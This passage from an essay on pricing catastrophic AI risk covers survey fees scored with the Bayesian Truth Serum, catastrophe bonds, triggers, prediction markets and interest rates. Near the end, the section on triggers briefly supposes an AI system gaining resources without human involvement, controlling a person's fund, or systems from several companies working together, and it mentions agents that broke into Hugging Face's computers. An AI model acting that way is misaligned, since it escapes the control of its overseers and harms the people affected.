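Experts still struggle to predict AI progress itself. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close for most tests but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, the hacking test that Murray and colleagues use in their model of cyber losses.

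In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model before the survey closed in May. A premium based on a yearly survey could therefore be out of date within weeks.

### How underwriters price a disputed probability

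An underwriter has to set a price, but can do so without deciding which forecaster is right. Several experiments have tested how professionals set prices when the probability is uncertain.

The earthquake survey that Kunreuther summarizes comes from *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993). Of the 896 underwriters who received the questionnaire, 171 replied. When only the probability was disputed, the average premium rose by roughly 20% to 40%, about half as much as when the size of the loss was disputed too.

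Robin Hogarth and Kunreuther had earlier asked actuaries and other economically sophisticated people to price insurance as buyers and as sellers. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (1989), they report that when a loss was unlikely, buyers paid more and sellers charged more for ambiguity, but sellers disliked it more than buyers did. This can prevent a sale that both sides want, because the seller adds more for ambiguity than the buyer will pay.

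Laure Cabantous then distinguished two kinds of ambiguity. Under *imprecision*, the experts agree on a range for the probability but can't narrow it further. Under *conflict*, each expert gives an exact figure, but the figures differ. If the average probability were the same in both cases, a premium based only on that average would be the same too.

In a 2007 study, Cabantous found that 78 French actuaries charged more for risks with ambiguous probabilities than for risks with known ones, and more when experts disagreed than when they agreed on an imprecise estimate. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), which she wrote with Denis Hilton, Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan, repeated the comparison with American insurers. Ambiguity added roughly 20% to 30% to the premium for a one-year policy. The insurers charged more for disagreement than for imprecision when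 covering floods and hurricanes, but less when covering house fires, possibly because they know enough about fires to form their own view when experts disagree.

AI risk is closer to hurricanes than to house fires in this respect, and it involves both kinds of ambiguity: disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that each accounted for about half the variation in the experts' forecasts. An insurer might therefore charge more after reading the experts' separate estimates than after reading one agreed range, although both summarize the same opinions.

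These markups are far too small to cover the disagreement about AI risk. If an insurer added 30% to a premium based on the superforecasters' 0.38%, it would be charging for a risk of about 0.49%, a sixth of the experts' 3%. The experiments also used hypothetical policies, so nobody lost money by setting a bad price. They show that underwriters dislike ambiguity, but they don't show whether underwriters can tell which expert's estimate is closer to the truth.

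### Trout's fee for training runs

Trout proposes dealing with the disagreement by surveying the experts every year and using the results to set the compulsory fee for training runs of AI models above a certain size. A government agency would estimate how bad each possible disaster would be, and the experts would estimate its probability.

If the agency values human extinction at $2 quadrillion, and the survey estimate is a 1 in a million chance that a training run of a certain size causes it, the fee for that run is $2 billion. With an estimate of 1 in 8 million, the fee would be $250 million. The agency would publish the fee scale in advance and keep it fixed until the next survey, so developers would know what a training run would cost.

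Trout wants developers to answer the survey because they know things about their systems that outsiders don't. A developer could reveal how dangerous it thinks a system is without revealing how the system works, which would help protect trade secrets and security. The survey should also be cheaper than having government inspectors try to find out everything the developer knows.

Trout's sample question is about the likelihood of a disaster from an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. To reward careful developers, the agency would also have to ask about particular safeguards or companies.

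Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research, aiming to support work that helps the whole industry reduce its fees. The money would be allocated through *quadratic financing*, which favors projects with many backers. In its standard form, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million to make a $16 million project, but it would add nothing to $4 million from a single developer.

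### How the Bayesian Truth Serum works

Developers have an obvious reason to give low estimates, and nobody can check the answers. Trout would therefore pay respondents using the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a scoring rule that the psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec published in *Science* in 2004. It has five steps:

1. Each person chooses an answer from a list. Here there are two answers, that a risk is "high" (above 1 in 10,000, say) or "low".
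2. Each person also predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer.
3. The organizer calculates the actual share for each answer and the average predicted share, using the geometric average.
4. Each person receives an *information score*, which is high if their answer was more common than people predicted.
5. Each person also receives a *prediction score*, which is highest if their own predictions were exactly right.

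If *x* is the actual share for an answer, *y* is the average predicted share and *p* is one person's own prediction, that person's score is

log(*x* / *y*) for the chosen answer + α × Σ *x* log(*p* / *x*) over all answers

The number α sets how much the prediction score counts.

Suppose 30% of experts answer "high", although people predicted 20% on average, and 70% answer "low", although people predicted 80%. Using natural logarithms, the information scores are

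"high": log(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.41

"low": log(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.13

The people who answered "high" score better, though they were in the minority, because their answer was *surprisingly common*. The prediction score penalizes experts by how far their predictions were from the actual split of answers, so a perfect prediction loses nothing. With α equal to 1, an expert who predicted 25% "high" and 75% "low" loses less than 0.01, while one who predicted 10% and 90% loses 0.15.

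People do better by answering honestly than by picking an unusual answer, because their own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose experts initially consider two situations equally likely. In one, the evidence of danger is strong and half of them will conclude that the risk is high. In the other, the evidence is weak and only a tenth will. An expert who finds the evidence convincing should suspect that it is strong and predict that 43% of colleagues will answer "high", while an unconvinced expert should predict 24%.

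Each expert therefore expects others to underestimate how common their own opinion is. If everyone else answers honestly, the expected information scores are:

| | Answers "high" | Answers "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Expert who believes the risk is high | 0.20 | −0.19 |
| Expert who believes the risk is low | −0.45 | 0.03 |

Both do better by telling the truth. The organizer can pay them according to their scores, and larger payments also give experts a reason to study the question before answering.

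### How the survey could go wrong

The scoring rule rewards experts for reporting their beliefs honestly, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. Superforecasters who honestly thought that AI had almost no chance of winning a mathematical gold medal by 2025 could have earned good scores for saying so. If experts share a mistaken assumption, or the agency recruits too many people from one movement, the fee will be wrong even though the survey accurately records what they believe.

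Collusion is a more direct threat, as Trout acknowledges. Suppose 100 people answer a question, and all of them predict that 5% will choose a certain answer. If 20 of them secretly agree to choose it, each gets an information score of log(0.20 / 0.05), or 1.39. They lose only 0.14 on the prediction score by pretending to expect 5%. Trout would impose heavy fines for collusion and reward whistleblowers. But the colluders only need to agree on one answer, which they could do in a conversation that leaves no record.

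Even without collusion, a developer could gain more from a lower fee than the survey pays it for honesty. Suppose the average of 100 estimates sets each developer's fee at $2 billion. A developer that answers zero instead of the average lowers its fee by 1%, or $20 million, so the survey would have to pay it more than that to answer honestly. If five developers did this, each would save $100 million.

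The median is the wrong number for an expected loss, although a few extreme answers can barely move it. If 51 experts say the chance is 1 in a million and 49 say it is 1 in 1,000, the median is 1 in a million and the average is about 1 in 2,000, so a fee based on the median would be about 490 times lower than one based on the average. The agency would have to choose between the average, which developers can influence, and the median, which in this example does not reflect the higher estimates of nearly half the experts.

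Trout also suggests leaving out a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. Developers could still agree to give low answers for one another, but each would be tempted to break the agreement and raise its competitors' costs. That temptation helps prevent collusion, but it could also lead developers to exaggerate. A developer that gave an estimate ten times the average would raise each competitor's $2 billion fee by about $180 million, so the payment for honesty would have to be large enough to prevent exaggeration as well.

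Trout therefore wants the vast majority of respondents to be independent experts. Finding enough of them could be difficult, because many people who understand the most advanced AI are employed by its developers, hope to be, or receive money from them. Others work for organizations that campaign for stricter rules.

Small samples also weaken the scoring rule, because Prelec's proof assumes a very large number of respondents. Suppose 30 experts predict that 5% of them will choose a certain answer. If one person chooses it, its information score is −0.41, but if three do, the score is 0.69, so two people can turn a penalty into a reward. Later researchers have designed versions for small groups. Small samples are a bigger problem for questions about extinction, because a useful survey needs a separate answer for each range of probabilities, perhaps from "above 1%" down to "below 1 in 10 million",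 and few experts would choose some of them.

Published surveys could also undermine the method. If everyone knows from a recent poll that 30% of experts will answer "high", they will all predict 30%, and both answers will have an information score of zero. Trout would bar participants from surveying experts just before the government does. But the Forecasting Research Institute regularly publishes its panel's forecasts, so a government would have to restrict public research on AI risk or ask questions nobody else was asking.

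### Paying people to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring, the simpler method used in the 2022 tournament, pays people for predicting what another group of forecasters will say. If those forecasters are competent and trying to be accurate, the best way to predict their answer is often to work out the right answer.

Scoring people on how well they predict others' forecasts gives them less reason to reveal private information than the Bayesian Truth Serum does. A developer that had discovered a serious danger would know that outsiders hadn't heard of it, and could earn a good score by predicting their low estimates. The Bayesian Truth Serum would reward the developer for reporting the danger if more people had discovered it than others expected. In the tournament, participants gave their own forecasts separately and were scored on their predictions of other people's, so a developer could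 predict the others carefully, collect its payment and enter any number as its own estimate.

The choice of method could also change the price. The institute and Hadshar report that the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the best fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. Replacing the superforecasters' 0.38% with 0.088% would reduce the yearly charge from $100 billion to about $23 billion, and replacing the experts' 3% with 0.24% would reduce it from $780 billion to about $62 billion.

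There is little reason to make that adjustment. The second figure comes from only five experts. The superforecasters scored better than the experts because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, whom many of them already knew. They were no better at predicting the experts' answers. People who hold the most common opinion also find it easier to guess what most people think, whether or not that opinion is right.

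### Tests of the two methods

Ray Weaver and Prelec tested the Bayesian Truth Serum in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2013). They asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized, and a third of the items didn't exist. People paid according to their Truth Serum scores claimed to recognize fewer of the fake items, even when the researchers also gave them a reason to exaggerate. Participants who were paid without an explanation of the rule also became more honest as the survey went on.

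Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the method on professionals who might have misconduct to hide. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012), they surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists and promised some of them a larger donation to charity for truthful answers. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The true rate is unknown, but few people would falsely confess to fraud, so the higher figure is probably closer to it.

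Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy tested whether surprisingly common answers are more likely to be true. Many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg expect others to make that mistake, so the right answer is more common than people predict. In *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (2017), choosing the surprisingly common answer produced about a fifth fewer errors than choosing the most common one. The method works when some people know the answer and understand why others get it wrong, and both sides of the debate over AI extinction think this describes them.

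Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock tested reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. They report in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that, on questions whose answers later became known, forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the real outcome, and more accurate than those with no reward for accuracy. They also had two separate teams of superforecasters estimate how many lives various COVID-19 policies would save, and the teams reached similar answers. Their agreement shows that the method is consistent, but both teams could have made the same mistake.

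Trout accepts that the Bayesian Truth Serum needs more testing. In the existing experiments, people gave up small payments or a little pride by telling the truth. A developer that answered Trout's survey truthfully could give up tens of millions of dollars, and it could pay specialists to find the most profitable lie. Before introducing the fee, a government could offer some participants a large bonus for moving the survey's result and see whether the payments for honesty still worked.

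## Whether bond and prediction markets can do the calculation

A survey has to pay experts to be honest, and a developer may gain more by lying than the survey pays. Investors who underestimate a risk lose their own money, so a market price might be a better guide to the probability of an AI disaster. The main candidates are catastrophe bonds and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.

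### How a catastrophe bond works

The company that wants protection, known as the *sponsor*, sets up a separate legal entity to sell the bond. The entity invests the buyers' money, the *principal*, in safe assets such as government debt. The sponsor pays the investors a *spread*, a yearly percentage of the principal, on top of the interest the safe assets earn. If an event specified in the contract, the *trigger*, occurs before the bond matures, some or all of the principal goes to the sponsor. Otherwise the investors get it all back.

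Insurers first sold catastrophe bonds in the 1990s, after Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake. Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Fermat Calls Surge in Cat-Bond Sales Breathtaking* (2026) quotes a fund manager who expects sales of about $24 billion this year.

The sponsor doesn't have to worry that its insurer will go bankrupt, because the money is already set aside. But the protection is expensive because each bond needs its own capital, while a reinsurer can use the same capital to back several risks. Trout and colleagues put the bonds' share of the cyber insurance market at only about 0.5%.

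### What the spread reveals

Suppose a bond has $100 million of principal, a 1% chance each year of losing all of it, and a spread of 4%. The sponsor pays $4 million a year. The investors' expected loss is $1 million, so the other $3 million is their reward for bearing the risk.

Someone who saw only the 4% spread could not work out the 1%, because other combinations give the same total:

| Yearly chance of total loss | Expected loss | Reward for bearing risk | Spread |
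|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.5 million | $3.5 million | 4% |
| 1% | $1 million | $3 million | 4% |
| 2% | $2 million | $2 million | 4% |
| 3% | $3 million | $1 million | 4% |

The spread gives a rough upper limit on the buyers' estimates of the risk, but not on anyone else's. Investors who thought the chance was above 4% would expect to lose money, so they probably wouldn't buy. A sponsor can still raise $100 million from a few optimistic funds, even if everyone else thinks the risk is 10% and stays away.

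Changes in the spread are also hard to interpret. If a bad hurricane season left investors short of money, they might demand 6% for the same bond even though their views on AI risk had not changed.

### A catastrophe bond for AI

Daniel Reti, who runs a startup that measures AI risk, and Gabriel Weil, who proposed the punitive damages for near misses, want AI developers to sponsor such bonds. They write in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) that governments could also require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a license.

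They assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of the principal each year. To this they add a reward of four to six times the expected loss:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

They compare their multiplier with that of past catastrophe bonds, which have paid roughly two to five times the expected loss. But the historical multiple is normally the whole spread divided by the expected loss. By that measure, their AI bond would pay five to seven times the expected loss, so even their lowest price is at the top of the historical range.

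Reti and Weil then estimate how much principal developers could afford to support. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support about $350 million to $500 million. They think regulation and growing investor confidence could increase the principal to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion is a tenth of the roughly $50 billion limit of private insurance.

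The 2% is their own estimate, and they acknowledge that the true probability is highly uncertain. If the yearly probability were 0.2%, a 10% spread would be 50 times the expected loss, but if it were 10%, the spread would only equal the expected loss and leave investors no reward.

The price is also meant to make developers more careful. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge tied to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices. Reti and Weil suggest that an industry body could build the index from the work of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Developers would have to disclose information about their risks and accept outside audits.

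The surcharge would have to apply to a lot of principal to change a developer's behavior. Suppose a careless developer pays 14% and a careful one pays 10%. On a $100 million bond, the difference is $4 million a year, which would not by itself persuade a developer to spend $10 million a year on removing a hazard. Developers could also game the index, as they could any other safety score.

Hurricane bonds help investors spread their risks because hurricanes usually do little harm to the stock market. An AI disaster, however, would probably push down the shares of AI companies at the same time as it wiped out the bond, so investors might dislike AI bonds even if they thought a disaster unlikely. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch, so many investors already have a lot of money at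 stake in AI. Reti and Weil suggest that bondholders could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but the spread would then have to cover the cost of those bets too.

Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also stay away because they didn't understand the contract or already owned too many AI shares. Trout and colleagues expect the complexity of the bonds, and the gap between what developers and investors know, to limit how much anyone can learn about the risk from the price. Weil also contributed to the report by Trout and colleagues, though its contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

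### Choosing the trigger

A *loss-based* trigger depends on what the disaster costs, which for an AI developer could be the damages that courts order it to pay. The payment then matches the loss closely, but victims and investors might wait years for the verdict. Reti and Weil also consider a trigger based on losses across the whole industry. This would avoid arguments about which developer was to blame, but a careful developer's bond would become riskier whenever its competitors were careless.

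A bond with a *parametric* trigger pays according to a measurement, such as a hurricane's air pressure. It can pay quickly because nobody has to add up the damage, but the measurement may not match the loss, a problem insurers call *basis risk*. Hurricane Beryl damaged Jamaica in July 2024 without triggering the country's $150 million bond, because the air pressure did not fall low enough. When the stronger Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, the bond paid in full. Jamaica evidently still thought this type of cover worthwhile, since the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes a $200 million replacement.

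The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how badly a trigger can work. In 2017, the bank sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of similar cover with reinsurers to get money quickly to poor countries facing an epidemic. The safer bonds paid 6.9 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, and the riskier ones paid 11.5 points above it (Alloway, 2020, *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped*).

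For Ebola, the contract paid out only if at least 20 people died in each of two countries. An outbreak that began in 2018 killed almost 2,300 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, but it didn't spread far or fast enough to meet the conditions. The investors kept their money, and the World Bank used $61.4 million from a separate fund to respond to that outbreak and a smaller one before it.

For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions:

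- At least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak.
- There were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the countries that the World Bank lends to.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases.
- Cases in those countries were growing exponentially.

COVID-19 first met the growth condition on March 31, 2020, and the firm in charge of the calculation announced the result in mid-April. By then, almost 150,000 people had died. The countries received $195.84 million, the last of it by the end of September.

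Such delays are expensive during an epidemic. *The devil's in the detail*, a review of ways to finance pandemic response, cites estimates that the cost of an effective response to the 2014 Ebola outbreak rose from $5 million in the first month to $490 million four months later.

The price of the bonds reflected the chance of meeting every condition in a 386-page prospectus before July 2020, not simply the chance of a pandemic. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argues that the triggers had to be late and complicated to make a payout less likely. This lets the sponsor offer a lower spread, so an epidemic bond can become cheaper even when the risk of an epidemic hasn't fallen.

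GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* blames the pandemic bond's problems on its complicated trigger but defends this kind of bond, pointing to earthquake bonds for Mexico and Peru that worked better. That seems fair, but earthquakes are much easier to measure than epidemics, and AI disasters may be harder to measure than either.

An outage at an AI supplier is probably the easiest case. Artemis, a trade publication that covers catastrophe bonds, reports that Brittany Baker of the cyber modeling firm CyberCube sees outages as the only clear use for a parametric trigger in cyber risk. For malicious software and widespread data loss, the two sides have no agreed way to report what happened.

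Even an outage trigger can miss a large loss. In the earlier example of 1,500 businesses that depended on one AI model, a three-day outage cost their insurer $120 million. Suppose that insurer buys a bond that pays $100 million if the model is down for at least 72 hours. If engineers restore it after 71 hours, the insurer owes about $117 million and gets nothing from the bond. The bond also would not pay if a fault left the model running but made it give wrong answers.

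A trigger for loss of control is even harder to define. Reti and Weil suggest one based on an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without human involvement. One reader asked what would happen if the resources were in a fund in the name of a person the AI controlled, or if several companies' systems had worked together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have met a trigger based on unauthorized access to another company's computers, whether or not anyone suffered a large loss. Reti and Weil propose putting the money in escrow when the technical failure occurs and releasing it once a court confirms liability, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

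### Who does the calculation

Investors in catastrophe bonds usually rely on a modeling firm to estimate the probability of a loss. The firm simulates many thousands of years of storms or earthquakes, works out how often the bond's trigger would occur, and gives investors an expected loss. Verisk's *Insurance-Linked Securities Practice* says the company modeled the first publicly issued catastrophe bond in 1996. A Verisk business, AIR Worldwide, later calculated whether COVID-19 had met the terms of the pandemic bonds.

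A market of a hundred investors may therefore depend on two or three models. If all the investors start from the same firm's 1% and demand a reward of 3%, the price contains only one estimate of the probability. Investors can adjust the figure if they distrust it, and large funds do run their own analyses. For hurricanes, they can also compare the model with more than a century of storm records.

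Pricing an AI bond would also require a model, so the difficulties of estimating losses from scenarios and expert judgments would remain. Trout and colleagues make the same point when they argue that these bonds cannot replace underwriting, standards and audits. The market would also test whether anyone would risk money on the model's estimate.

### No AI bond so far

Nobody appears to have issued a catastrophe bond for AI by late 2026. In May, Leung and colleagues wrote that such bonds had not formed because there was no accepted parametric trigger. An outage or the withdrawal of a faulty model, used as a trigger, might have little connection to insurers' losses. In September, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) still described AI as a "future factor" for the market. Even for cyber risk, 2026 had seen no catastrophe bond of the type that companies usually sell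 to large investors.

A small private bond could have escaped notice. When the insurer AXA XL sold $67.5 million of bonds privately this year, Artemis assumed they covered natural disasters, and only later learned that they covered terrorism in the United States. Those bonds suggest that investors will accept the risk of some deliberate, man-made disasters. They pay a spread of 6%, and their trigger is the insurance industry's total loss, which is easier to define for terrorism than for AI.

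### A bet that nobody can collect

A prediction market avoids some of these complications because its contracts can be small and simple. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a hurricane hits Miami this year and trades at 5 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% expects to make 5 cents by buying "yes", and one who thinks it is 1% expects to make money by buying "no" for 95 cents. If the stakes are small, neither needs much reward for bearing the risk, so the price should be close to a probability.

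Prediction markets don't work for human extinction. A "yes" contract pays only if extinction happens, and then nobody can collect. A selfish trader should therefore value it at zero whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 90%. People might still buy it to make a point, or hoping to resell it to someone more frightened, but those motives would not make the price accurate.

The price could also stay too high. Suppose a ten-year contract trades at 3 cents and everyone thinks extinction is impossible. Buying "no" costs 97 cents and pays $1 in ten years, a return of about 0.3% a year. If government bonds pay 4%, nobody has a good reason to correct the price until "yes" rises above 32 cents. An exchange could reduce this second distortion by paying interest on the money that traders have staked, but buyers of "yes" still could not collect after an extinction.

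### Paying the believer first

In an *apocalypse bet*, the doubter pays immediately and the believer repays a larger sum if the world survives. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030.

The arrangement is really a loan that the borrower doesn't have to repay after an apocalypse. If the doubter pays *A*, the believer owes *B* after *T* years, and the interest rate above inflation is *r*, the bet breaks even when the probability of apocalypse is

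*p* = 1 − *A*(1 + *r*)ᵀ / *B*

In the bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky, *A* is $100, *B* is $200 and *T* is about 13. The break-even probability is 50% if *r* is zero, about 35% if it is 2%, and about 6% if it is 5%. Inferring a probability from the bet therefore requires knowing what interest rate each man could get elsewhere.

Small probabilities would barely affect the interest rate. On an ordinary ten-year loan of $100 at 2%, the borrower repays $121.90. If both sides agree that there is a 1% chance of apocalypse, the repayment should be $123.13, or 2.1% interest. The lender's doubts about repayment could easily affect the rate by more than that extra tenth of a percentage point.

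The lender could demand security, but a believer who has to lock away $200 has no extra money to spend before the end. A house works better as security because the owner can keep living in it. Even so, people can borrow only as much as their property and income allow, so a few believers with good credit would strongly influence the price. Some of them might accept bad odds to get money now for preventing the disaster.

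### Betting on something smaller

A market can also cover near misses that leave people alive to collect the payout. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI accident kills at least 100 people by the end of 2028, and it trades at 5 cents. If there is one extinction for every 100 such accidents, the price implies a 0.05% chance of extinction. If there is one for every 10,000, it implies 0.0005%. Traders can supply the 5%, but someone else has to estimate the ratio, and there is no historical record to base that estimate on either.

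A higher chance of a near miss this year could even mean a lower chance of extinction later, because a frightening accident might lead governments to impose strict rules. A contract on near misses would also reward anyone who bought "yes" and then caused one, so the exchange would have to keep the stakes low.

Hanson has suggested trading tickets to a refuge that could survive a global disaster. Their price should rise as people become more worried, and the winners would be alive to benefit. But the price would also depend on how much rich people would pay to survive and whether they thought the refuge would work, which it might not if an AI system were hunting down survivors.

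### Reading the answer from interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish look for the answer in a market that already exists. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, they argue that people who expect to die soon have less reason to save. If enough people thought this way, lenders would be scarce and interest rates would rise. Rates would also rise if people expected AI to make them much richer, because they would want to spend some of that future wealth now. A simple version of the standard formula is

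*r* = ρ + γ*g* + δ

Here *r* is the interest rate above inflation, ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth in consumption per person, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. The number γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and *g* is 1%. With no danger of extinction, the interest rate is 2%, and a bond that pays $1,000 in 30 years is worth $552 today. If the yearly chance of extinction is 3%, the rate is 5% and the bond is worth $231. An investor who sees the danger before everyone else can bet against the bond and collect when its price falls, before any extinction occurs. This is an advantage over a prediction market, but the investor profits only if others recognize the danger in time.

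In 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low interest rates that markets did not expect either kind of transformation within about 30 years. AI has advanced very quickly since then, so rates may have been low because investors overlooked how fast it could advance.

The formula cannot distinguish a risk of extinction from faster growth. In the example, a rate of 5% could mean a 3% yearly chance of extinction with 1% growth, or no chance of extinction with 4% growth. An insurer would want to charge a high premium in the first case and none in the second.

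The risks in most forecasts are also too small to detect in interest rates. If the danger were the same every year, the experts' 3% chance of extinction by 2100 would add about 0.04 percentage points to rates, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would add about 0.005. Long-term rates often move by more than 0.04 points in a day. Even the 20% estimated by the concerned participants in the 2023 study would add only about 0.3 points, which a small change in expected growth or government borrowing could hide.

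People may not respond to AI as the formula assumes, either. Workers who expected AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that interest rates on long-term US bonds typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In a simple model like the one above, that means investors had become less worried about extinction, less hopeful about growth, or both, but we can't tell which from the rates alone.

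### How large a loss a market can price

Markets could probably price AI losses of up to a few billion dollars if the trigger is easy to verify and has a yearly chance of around 1% or more. A long outage at a major AI supplier is a good candidate. Investors would still need a model of how often such outages happen, and a bond's spread would overstate their probability. But comparing the spreads on several bonds with different triggers would at least show which events investors considered more likely.

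A small bond could also provide some information about the risk of a societal-scale disaster without covering the losses. Investors in a $100 million bond might lose their principal only if AI caused more than $100 billion of insured damage. But suppose they want at least 2% a year, on top of the expected loss, for tying up their money in an unfamiliar risk. If the yearly chance of the disaster is 0.01%, the minimum spread is 2.01%, and if the chance is ten times higher, it is 2.1%. A slight change in the extra return investors demand would therefore hide a tenfold change in the risk.

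A bond that lost its principal only if everyone died would pay a spread close to zero no matter how dangerous AI became, for the same reason that a quadrillion-dollar extinction policy would cost almost nothing.
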